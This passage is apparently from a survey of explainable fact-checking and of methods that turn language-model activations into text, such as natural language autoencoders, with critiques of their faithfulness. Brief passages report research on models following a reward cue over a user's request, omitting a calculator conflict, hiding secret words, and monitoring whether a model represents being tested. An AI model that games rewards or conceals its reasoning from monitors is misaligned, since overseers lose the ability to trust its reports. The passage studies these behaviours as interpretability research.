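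The loss is T5's ordinary cross-entropy over all the tokens, with no loss weights to choose. A label takes up a few tokens and an explanation perhaps twenty, so most of the loss terms come from the explanation. This did little harm to the predictions. The 11-billion-parameter version reached 92.3% on e-SNLI, above the previous best of 91.6%. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 86.6, compared with 87.6 for the same model without explanations.

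Crowdworkers judged that 90% of the model's e-SNLI explanations supported the predicted label, compared with 78% of the human explanations. On CoS-E the figures were 30% and 16%, largely because many of the human explanations are nonsense. For example, one question asks what a girl thought boys had, and the explanation for the answer "cooties" is "american horror comedy film directed". Narang and colleagues suspect that the model has picked up some of the datasets' quirks, and do not think it explains better than people.

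One of their examples resembles the invented case of the sleeping guitarist. The first sentence describes a person about to roll a bowling ball, and the second says that a person is napping on a couch. The model predicts a contradiction and explains that nobody can do both at once. The explanation is sound, but the model wrote the label first, and the word "napping" alone may have been enough to produce it.

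Since the label comes first, users can also leave out the explanation. A model trained on a mixture of examples with and without the "explain" prompt gives only the label when the prompt is missing. Narang and colleagues used such a mixture to test how many explanations the model needs. With 100 explanations and all of e-SNLI's labels, accuracy stayed roughly constant, and the model's explanations still matched the reference texts better than any earlier model's. If 100 explanations are enough, the model is probably learning the form of an explanation more than anything about the task.

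*Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) applies the one-string format to fact-checking. A search program retrieves up to 20 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia or from climate science publications. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the claim, and the decoder then uses all of them at once to write the label and the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues' text windows, by contrast, may not all have included the claim.

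The best version got 80% of labels right with two possible labels and 59% with three. A BERT classifier that received the claim and the reference explanation got 79% and 55%. Bhatia and colleagues take this as a sign that generating explanations helps the prediction, but the comparison can't show that because the two systems also use different language models and receive different evidence. The one-point difference on the two-label test also amounts to about two claims. A footnote gives a more direct comparison, reporting similar results when the label and the explanation had separate training objectives.

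Some of the generated explanations contain errors that readers can't detect from the label alone. For the claim that human emissions of carbon dioxide cannot possibly acidify the oceans, the model's explanation is that carbon dioxide raises the oceans' pH. The explanation mentions the relevant concepts but gets the chemistry backwards, because acidification lowers pH.

The choice of reference texts mattered too. For the claim that the sea level at Tuvalu isn't rising, a model trained on evidence sentences from Wikipedia wrote about unusually high spring tides, which are temporary. It scored 0.75 for similarity to the reference, which was also about these tides. Another model, trained on only 90 explanations by climate scientists, wrote that greenhouse gases are raising the global sea level, fastest in the tropical Pacific, and scored 0.22. When three annotators compared the two models on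 25 claims, they preferred the one trained on the scientists' texts, with an average rank of 1.36 against 1.64.

### E-BART reads the verdict off a finished explanation

Brand and colleagues describe E-BART as predicting and explaining jointly, and in the table's terms it is an explanation-first model. It adapts BART, an encoder-decoder language model, by placing a single "joint prediction head" on top of the decoder. One part of the head turns the decoder's vectors into words. The other part turns only the vector at the end of the sequence into scores for the verdicts. Each token in BART's decoder can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the final vector can reflect the whole explanation.

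During training, the decoder receives the reference explanation and learns to predict each word from the ones before it. At the end of that same text, the head learns to predict the verdict. The weights of the two losses are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. In use there is no reference explanation, so the process takes two steps:

1. The decoder writes an explanation word by word. It keeps several candidate versions as it goes and finally chooses the most probable.
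2. The program runs the decoder once more over the finished explanation and reads off the verdict from the vector near the end.

The model therefore learns to judge claims using GPT-3's explanations but later has to use its own. GPT-3's explanations sometimes make the verdict obvious. For the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, GPT-3 gives "Janet Leigh was capable of writing", so the head has little to infer. E-BART's own explanation, that she wrote four books, including two novels, is more informative, but the head has to infer from it that she could write.

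Brand and colleagues used the e-FEVER claims that have a real explanation to compare E-BART with Separate-BART, which uses one BART model for the verdict and another for the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy, three labels | Accuracy, without "not enough info" | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-BART | 78.2% | 87.2% | 71.4 |
| Separate-BART | 78.9% | 88.1% | 71.0 |

The differences are small, and Brand and colleagues conclude that the model can explain without getting worse at its main task. They also report that its verdicts agree with its explanations slightly more often than those of the separate models do. However, memory limits led them to train the models with different batch sizes. *In Crowd Veritas* also argues that a single model is more practical because training two takes either twice the hardware or twice the time. But anyone who wants only E-BART's verdict still has to wait for it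 to write the explanation.

The order lets the explanation influence the verdict, but the decoder can also access the encoded evidence at every step, so the head can rely on that instead. One of Brand and colleagues' examples suggests that it sometimes does. The claim is that CBS is the network that aired the series *The Millers*, and the evidence states that the series ran for two seasons on CBS. E-BART generates an explanation that the series aired on CBS but that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it", then correctly predicts "supports". The relevant evidence was present, and the second half of the explanation argues against the verdict, though Brand and colleagues present the example as showing that the model can indicate when it lacks relevant evidence.

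### One encoder, a decoder and a separate head

Cekinel and Karagoz built a model on T5's encoder and decoder, with parallel heads for the summary and the verdict. Its input is the claim and the five evidence sentences most similar to it. The verdict head uses the encoder's vectors and, unlike the one in E-BART, is not connected to the decoder.

They tried two ways of weighting the losses. One fixes the weights in advance: equal for PUBHEALTH, and 0.2 for the summary and 0.8 for the verdict on e-FEVER. On PUBHEALTH they also made errors on the rarer labels count for more, by a factor of 2.5 for "mixture" and 7 for "unproven". The other method, uncertainty weighting, comes from computer vision and lets the model learn the weights. In its usual form the loss is

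$$L=\frac{L_{\text{summary}}}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{L_{\text{verdict}}}{\sigma_c^2}+\ln\sigma_s+\ln\sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are two extra numbers that training adjusts. A large $\sigma$ reduces the weight of its task, and the logarithm keeps it from growing without limit. For a given task loss $L_k$, the total is lowest when $\sigma_k^2 = 2L_k$, and the weighted loss $L_k/\sigma_k^2$ is then ½. Both tasks end up contributing the same amount, which is roughly what Atanasova and colleagues achieved by trial and error.

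Cekinel and Karagoz used both T5 and Flan-T5, which is T5 trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. In this table, "alone" means the model was trained for only one task.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, joint | ROUGE-L, alone | ROUGE-L, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, T5 | 71.05% | 70.32% | 27.16 | 28.60 |
| PUBHEALTH, Flan-T5 | 73.56% | 76.64% | 29.54 | 28.41 |
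| e-FEVER, T5, fixed weights | 73.61% | 75.26% | 65.09 | 67.26 |
| e-FEVER, T5, learned weights | 73.61% | 74.28% | 65.09 | 66.49 |
| e-FEVER, Flan-T5, fixed weights | 78.87% | 79.91% | 67.92 | 65.88 |
| e-FEVER, Flan-T5, learned weights | 78.87% | 79.02% | 67.92 | 67.97 |

On PUBHEALTH, joint training made Flan-T5 better at verdicts and worse at summaries, and did the opposite for T5. The two joint models' summaries have almost the same ROUGE-L scores (28.60 and 28.41). Their summary results changed in opposite directions because Flan-T5 scored more than two points higher than T5 when both were trained on summaries alone. On e-FEVER, T5 improved on both tasks. Flan-T5's summaries got worse with fixed task weights but not with learned ones, so the drop may be due more to the summary weight of 0.2 than to joint training itself.

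Flan-T5's accuracy on PUBHEALTH rose by 3.08 points, the largest improvement in verdicts, which amounts to 38 more correct verdicts out of 1,233. Its macro F1 rose from 61.39 to 65.18, still below the 70.52 that Kotonya and Toni had reached with a separate verdict model. The accuracy gain would be a little under two standard errors if the two accuracies came from independent samples, but variation between training runs is a bigger concern.

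Cekinel and Karagoz publish the results of 28 runs of the joint T5 model with different loss weights, in which macro F1 ranges from 48.6 to 60.8. Several combinations of settings appear twice, one of them with macro F1 scores of 51.12 and 58.33. Either an unlisted setting changed between those two runs, or the same settings can give results seven points apart. How the weight is divided between the tasks makes no visible difference. Macro F1 averages 55.7, 55.4, 54.0 and 56.3 as the weight of the verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

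The reported result for the joint T5 model matches, to two decimal places, a result from a similar search over the size of the verdict head. It therefore seems to be the best of many runs, chosen and scored on the same claims. A joint model has more settings to try than a single-task model, and so more chances of a lucky run. Cekinel and Karagoz acknowledge that performance varied a lot with the settings, but they don't report averages over repeated runs.

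### The drinking study

Cekinel and Karagoz illustrate the model with the PUBHEALTH claim "Study says too many Americans still drink too much". According to the evidence, 64% of men and 79% of women had drunk no alcohol on the day in question, and another 18% of men and 10% of women had stayed within the recommended amounts. According to the journalist's summary, 18% of men and 11% of women drink more than federal guidelines recommend on any given day, and 8% of men and 3% of women are heavy drinkers.

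The generated summary says that Americans drink too much "even if they don't drink at all on any given day". Taken literally, this means that people who drank nothing drank too much. The sentence may be a garbled version of what the figures show, which is that many Americans do not drink on a given day while others drink too much. It merges the two groups, leaves out every number and otherwise repeats the claim.

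The label for this claim is "true", and Cekinel and Karagoz say this summary can count as an explanation of the model's reasoning. If the summary were faithful, the model would have reached the right verdict through a contradiction. The head more likely reached it some other way. The claim reads like one of the news agency headlines that Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true, and a model could learn to label such headlines "true" without using any of the percentages.

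In another example, the failure is more obvious. The claim is that Queen Elizabeth II wore a ruby tiara as a slight against Donald Trump. According to the evidence, she had worn it on many occasions and with many other leaders. The decoder writes a garbled question about whether she wore the tiara as a "Sighting of Disrespect" instead of giving a reason, and the head predicts "unproven" when the dataset's label is "false". The question doesn't explain why the model chose "unproven" or show whether the encoder captured the evidence about the other occasions.

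### Is the summary post-hoc?

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after a model has made its prediction. Cekinel and Karagoz say their method should not count as post-hoc, because the model derives the summary from the evidence and the summary serves to justify the verdict. Çekinel's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Multilingual, Multimodal and Explainable Approaches for Automated Fact-Checking Problem*, still presents the summary as the explanation for the predicted label.

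The model produces the summary and the verdict from one encoding, so no separate system explains a finished decision here. During training, the errors of both tasks adjust the encoder, so learning to summarise can change which features of the evidence are available to the verdict head. Once training is over, though, neither output affects the other. Changing the head to answer "false" wherever it now answers "true" would not alter the summary of the drinking study, and the verdicts would stay the same if the decoder were removed.

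The summary and the verdict still share an encoding, but the head that predicts the verdict can rely on a shortcut in it while the decoder that writes the summary uses the rest. The cross-stitch layers in Atanasova and colleagues' extractive model at least mix the features of the two tasks before the outputs split.

The term "post-hoc" is also a poor guide to whether an explanation depends on the verdict. It applies more obviously to a label-first model like that of Narang and colleagues, which writes its explanation after the verdict. Yet this is the only design in the table in which the verdict can affect the explanation. Cekinel and Karagoz's model avoids explaining after the fact, but only because its decoder never receives the verdict.

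### Which task gains from joint training

In these experiments, adding explanations to the training has seldom made the verdicts much less accurate. Accuracy changed by −0.05 points in Camburu and colleagues' label-first model, −0.7 in E-BART and between −0.7 and +3.1 in Cekinel and Karagoz's models. Only Camburu and colleagues averaged over repeated runs, and their change was the closest to zero. Joint training improved T5's summaries on both datasets, barely changed BART's, and worsened or did not change Flan-T5's, which were already better. Joint training may help most with whichever task the base model is worse at, but this is a guess, because there are so few models and almost no repeated runs.

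Su, Li and colleagues (2026) compared output orders in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They trained language models to predict from medical records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. A language model given the correct answer wrote an explanation for each training record. Su and colleagues then trained each of two models in three ways: with the label alone, with the explanation before the label, and with the same explanation after it. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who later developed dementia above a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

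| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Explanation-first training did worst with both models. Across a larger set of 504 configurations, which did not include the label-first order, training on labels alone averaged 0.734 and training with explanations first averaged about 0.60. Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, and adding five worked examples with explanations to the prompt improved predictions from about 0.56 to 0.65 in models without this training.

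Su and colleagues suggest that the trouble arises because the label follows an explanation written by someone who knew the answer during training, but follows the model's own explanation, which may be wrong, during use. E-BART has the same mismatch, though it lost less than a point of accuracy. Most e-FEVER claims can probably be settled from a sentence or two of evidence, which leaves less room for error in the explanation than a sparse medical history does.

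The order seems to matter less for models that are only prompted, not trained further. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both now several generations old, to label claims and quote the supporting evidence in either order. On scientific claims, GPT-4 got 87.0% right with the label first and 83.3% with the evidence first. On health claims, it got 83.5% and 78.3%, but the 78.3% excludes the 15% of cases in which GPT-4 failed to quote anything that was in the document. Gemini did slightly better with the evidence first, by a point or less. Elbakian and Carton say in summary that the order doesn't matter, although they also report that the differences for GPT-4 were significant.

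Designers can make the verdict depend more on the explanation by withholding the evidence when the model chooses the verdict. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that writes one justification for the claim and one against it. It then prompts a language model to choose the verdict from these two texts and consider no other evidence. The verdict can no longer come from evidence that neither justification mentions, though the model could still use the wording of the claim as a shortcut. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) instead trains one model to answer questions about images in both orders, explanation first and answer first, with identical explanations.

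Like the explanations in Su and colleagues' experiment, fact-checkers' justifications are normally written by someone who already knows the answer. A model trained to write such a justification before predicting the verdict may therefore face the same mismatch. Putting the verdict first avoids this, but then the explanation cannot affect the verdict.

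## Generating explanations from a model's hidden layers

A second network can also generate explanations by reading the hidden layers of an already trained model. The model computes its verdict layer by layer, so anything it relies on has to pass through its activations. If it predicts a contradiction because of the word "sleeping", the effect of that word must be somewhere in those activations. A text generator that receives them might therefore be able to state the actual reason.

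Training a generator to explain predictions from hidden layers is difficult because it learns from target texts, and the readily available ones were written by people who never saw the activations. Activations also usually contain much more information than the model uses for its prediction. In the sleeping guitarist example, they probably still contain the guitar, which a human explanation would mention. The generator therefore gets a lower loss for finding the guitar and writing that nobody can play while asleep than for correctly reporting the model's shortcut. Better access to the hidden layers can thus make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful.

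### Describing birds from a classifier's activations

Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, tried this with a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Each photograph came with ten descriptions by people, who had picked out features that distinguish the species, such as a white belly or eyebrow. An existing image network turned each photograph into 8,192 numbers, and a small classifier turned these into a probability for each species. Barratt then joined everything that the classifier computes into one long vector. With a single hidden layer, this vector is

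$$r(x) = [f_1, f_2, f_3], \qquad f_1 = x, \quad f_2 = \mathrm{relu}(W_2x+b_2), \quad f_3 = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1f_2+b_1)$$

where $x$ stands for the image features, $f_2$ for the hidden layer and $f_3$ for the 200 probabilities. An LSTM, a network that writes one word at a time, receives $r(x)$ at every step and learns to reproduce the human descriptions.

Barratt trained InterpNET's classifier first and its LSTM afterwards, and stopped the gradient at $r(x)$ so that errors in the text could not change the classifier. In a joint model with a shared encoder, those errors can change the classifier.

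METEOR, the main score in the results, measures overlap with the reference text and also gives credit for words of similar meaning.

| What the text generator receives | METEOR | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 | 81.3% |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 81.3% |
| Everything, one hidden layer | 36.1 | 81.5% |
| Everything, two hidden layers | 37.9 | 79.0% |
| Everything, three hidden layers | 31.7 | 76.7% |

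Barratt takes the high scores as substantial evidence that the activations contain the reasoning behind the classification. This is hard to accept, because a generator that received only the class probabilities scored 35.0, within three points of the best result. Those probabilities are the classifier's output and do not show how it reached them. Birds of one species mostly look alike, so a generator given the species can write a good description without any information about what the classifier used. Barratt suspects something similar, that this generator memorised the best description for each species.

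The remaining 2.9 points could come from the hidden layers or from the photograph, because the vector $r(x)$ includes the image features and Barratt did not test a generator that receives only those features and the class probabilities. Adding more activations did not reliably help, since the version with three hidden layers scored below the one that received only the image. Barratt attributes this to overfitting.

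One printed example shows how little an explanation can reveal about the input it was generated from. For a photograph of a tree sparrow, the generator given only the image and the generator given only the probabilities wrote the same sentence about a brown crown, brown primaries (the long wing feathers) and a brown belly.

This shortcut would probably be weaker in fact-checking, because the label "false" contains much less information about a claim than "tree sparrow" does about a bird.

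### Putting questions to an activation

Later methods use a language model, called the verbaliser, to generate the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them. Patchscopes takes the activation of one token from the target model, the one under study, and inserts it into the verbaliser as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser then completes the sentence. This method needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, using answers that researchers know from the original input. It also passes on the activations of all tokens in a layer instead of just one.

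Earlier researchers had tested both methods with factual questions. For example, the target might process a text about the United States, and the verbaliser would have to name the country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question but no activations. The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of question.

| Language model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
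|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These tests give no reason to think that a verbaliser conveys more than the input, which its user normally has already. They don't show that LIT ignores the activations, its only source of information about the subject, but LIT could be recovering the words "United States" from them and then answering from its own knowledge.

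Li and colleagues showed that this approach is possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations and giving the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3. Llama 3's accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of question, was again 0.64.

Li and colleagues then tried to separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's. They invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies, which the verbaliser never saw. When the details fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country in 72% of cases. When the details were shuffled among the people, this fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up details, it got no answers right, although the target had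 learned them.

In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned about the invented people, but the target had never encountered them. LIT still gave the "right" answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from the target's activations.

The models in these experiments have only about 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are question answering. Still, a verbaliser for a fact-checking model could fail in the same way. If asked why the model rated Johnson's oil-spill claim false, it could recover the claim from the activations and write its own rebuttal. The rebuttal might be correct, but it would give the verbaliser's reasons rather than the model's.

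### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbaliser without human explanations or prepared questions. An autoencoder is a pair of networks that compress something and then reconstruct it. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed form is ordinary English. It works as follows:

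1. The target model processes a text, and the program takes the activation $h$ of one token from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target without the layers after the chosen one, receives only $z$ and computes an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation.

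Training minimises the average squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returns this average has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through its choice of words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward of $-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Training then makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

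Unmodified copies of the target model wrote nonsense when they were given an activation as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text up to a given token. The verbaliser learned to turn the activation into that summary, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summary back into the activation. This produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start, since the reconstruction loss does not require the text to be readable or true.

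The method thus only partly replaces human explanations as the main target. The verbaliser starts out as a summariser of the input, which is what Li and colleagues worry about.

An FVE in this range is also weaker evidence about the descriptions than one might expect, because a verbaliser could evidently score well by copying a few words of the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They used a different target model, Qwen3-8B, so the figures are not directly comparable.

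### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the target model does. They gave the target, Claude Opus 4.6, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

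They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They added this direction to the target's real activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

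With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", the added direction might just make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with another test, in which a user asks for an odd number but a line of code in the prompt shows that even numbers earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did. The word "odd" was not part of the edit, so making the edited words more likely cannot explain this result.

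The descriptions also contain many invented details. In the rhyme test, they included a quotation of an earlier line that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating individual facts with suspicion.

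The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that this rate increased in several open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. They reduced the increase by training the verbaliser to describe a distribution of possible activations instead of a single one.

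### True descriptions and near misses

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that the training objective makes such errors likely. The reward depends only on how closely the reconstruction matches one activation. The training never compares a true description with a false one, so it doesn't require a description to rule anything out.

To test this, Denamganaï used the reconstructor of one released NLA to turn candidate descriptions back into activations, then measured how close each was to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the verbaliser's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The verbaliser's description produced the closer activation in all 320 comparisons.

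Another language model then made rival descriptions by changing a single claim in the verbaliser's description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96% of the words the same. The original description won against these only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 35 cases remained after a check that the edit had changed the meaning, so the standard error is 6.7 points and the result is about one and a half standard errors above chance.

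In these comparisons, the "true" description is whatever the verbaliser wrote, which Denamganaï has to assume is correct. Because verbalisers often invent details, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. The study also covers only one NLA and tests only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. It did not test claims about the model's own processing, which cannot be checked this way.

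A larger audit supports the same conclusion. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in an NLA's descriptions of web text and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. When a topic was known to be in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be closer to 7%.

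Dingeto also found that paraphrasing a description hardly affected the reconstruction, while hiding the description's content words ruined it. The reconstruction seems to depend on the gist, partly because many details are not in the activation. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the gist. A verbaliser that describes details missing from the activation has to make them up.

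The two networks might also develop a private code, in which words help the reconstructor even though their ordinary meaning is false. Dingeto observed this in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial texts whose true content was known exactly. The false wording lost most of its effect when an independently trained reconstructor was used instead. Larger NLAs show little sign of such a code so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French reduced FVE only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, rewording a description without changing its meaning moved the result 2.1% of the way towards that of a description from another conversation.

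### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even if verbalisers stopped inventing details, a successful reconstruction would not show that a description explains anything. They imagine a description that lists the words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then states the activation's purpose, which is to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the reconstruction score might not change if the stated purpose were deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Only altering the activation and observing the output would show which account is correct.

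Their example of such an experiment comes from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and researchers found a component that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the explanation that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A reconstruction test couldn't provide this support, because "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas and might help a reconstructor equally, though only the first shows how Texas came into the answer.

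Šekrst and Geld concede that, in practice, the explanatory part of a description will usually shift the reconstruction a little. But they argue that the explanation gets credit for moving the estimate closer to the real activation, whether or not it is true. The reconstructor's design strengthens their case, because what an activation does depends on the layers after it, and the reconstructor doesn't have those layers.

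Šekrst and Geld accept that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme test, which is an intervention, shows a causal link between the state and the output. However, this evidence comes from changing the activation and watching the model, not from the reconstruction score, so it may not answer the objection. Šekrst and Geld also think the reward experiment leaves open whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because the same edit could affect all three.

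Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend checking descriptions by other means, which worked well in one case. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate method, which traces how internal components influence the output, supported this explanation.

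Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people need them most. One use of NLAs is to detect whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. The descriptions mention testing more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the test looks more realistic. But a state that only responds to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern, and nobody can observe the model's "belief" directly.

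Identifying what a model represents is also different from explaining its verdict. While a model processes Mariano's article, its activations may well represent the two blowouts of 1970. A verbaliser could report this correctly even if the model rated the claim false because of the word "last".

### Evidence that activations add something

For some kinds of content, there is a fairly good answer to Li and colleagues' objection that verbalisers may only be restating the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three models, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever writing it. All three processed exactly the same text, yet a verbaliser trained only on their common base model gave a different answer for each. A system that only recovered the input text could not have told the three models apart.

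Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from that of a model fine-tuned to keep a secret word, then used a verbaliser to describe the difference in words. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. Training the verbaliser further on such differences improved the results for models it had not been trained on. However, a single word added by fine-tuning is probably much easier to find than the grounds for a verdict.

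Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text itself or only an NLA's descriptions of activations from the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question.

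So the activations contained information that the model did not use when it answered directly. A much stronger model could also find this information in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. Part of Qwen's gain may also come from the warm start, in which the verbaliser learned from descriptions written by another strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training Qwen on the same descriptions while letting it read the text would be a fairer comparison.

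Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method by giving their verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. In the last 50 rounds of training, a language model also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Together, these changes improved most of their scores, including the accuracy of claims. But when they applied the accuracy reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer errors mainly by becoming vague.

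Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including one that measured whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. This fits the view that good reconstruction and good explanation are separate goals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the reconstructor more can replace details useful to a reader.

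Another of their tests comes closest to examining what drove a decision. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by a question in which the square marked a wrong one. If Qwen answered that question wrongly, the square may have caused the error, or Qwen may have got it wrong anyway. Bazzani and Mossing distinguished these cases by removing the square and asking again. They then had a language model use the NLA's description to judge which case applied.

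Neither the improved design nor training beyond the first 100 rounds raised the score on this test. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different input. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

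### Training on the results of experiments

Another remedy is to change the texts that the explaining model learns to produce. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues train the explaining model on the results of experiments on the model being explained. An explanation is then correct if it matches what that model actually did. Neither human explanations nor the reconstruction loss can guarantee this match.

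In one task, the target completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and to what. In another task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer has to predict what happens without the hint. The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

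| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained to explain | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the cases with a hint, although the data contained roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. Training corrected most of this underprediction, so a model can learn to report that a hint determined its answer.

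Li, Guo and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. Qwen's lead on the hint task may have a simpler explanation. A trained copy of Qwen still answers questions much as Qwen does, so it can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. The prediction would still be useful, but it would not require the model to examine its internal processing.

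The explanations are also very limited, stating only in fixed wording that an answer would change and what it would change to. Extending the method to fact-checking would require running experiments on thousands of claims, such as removing one evidence sentence at a time, and then training the model to report the results. Even then, Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

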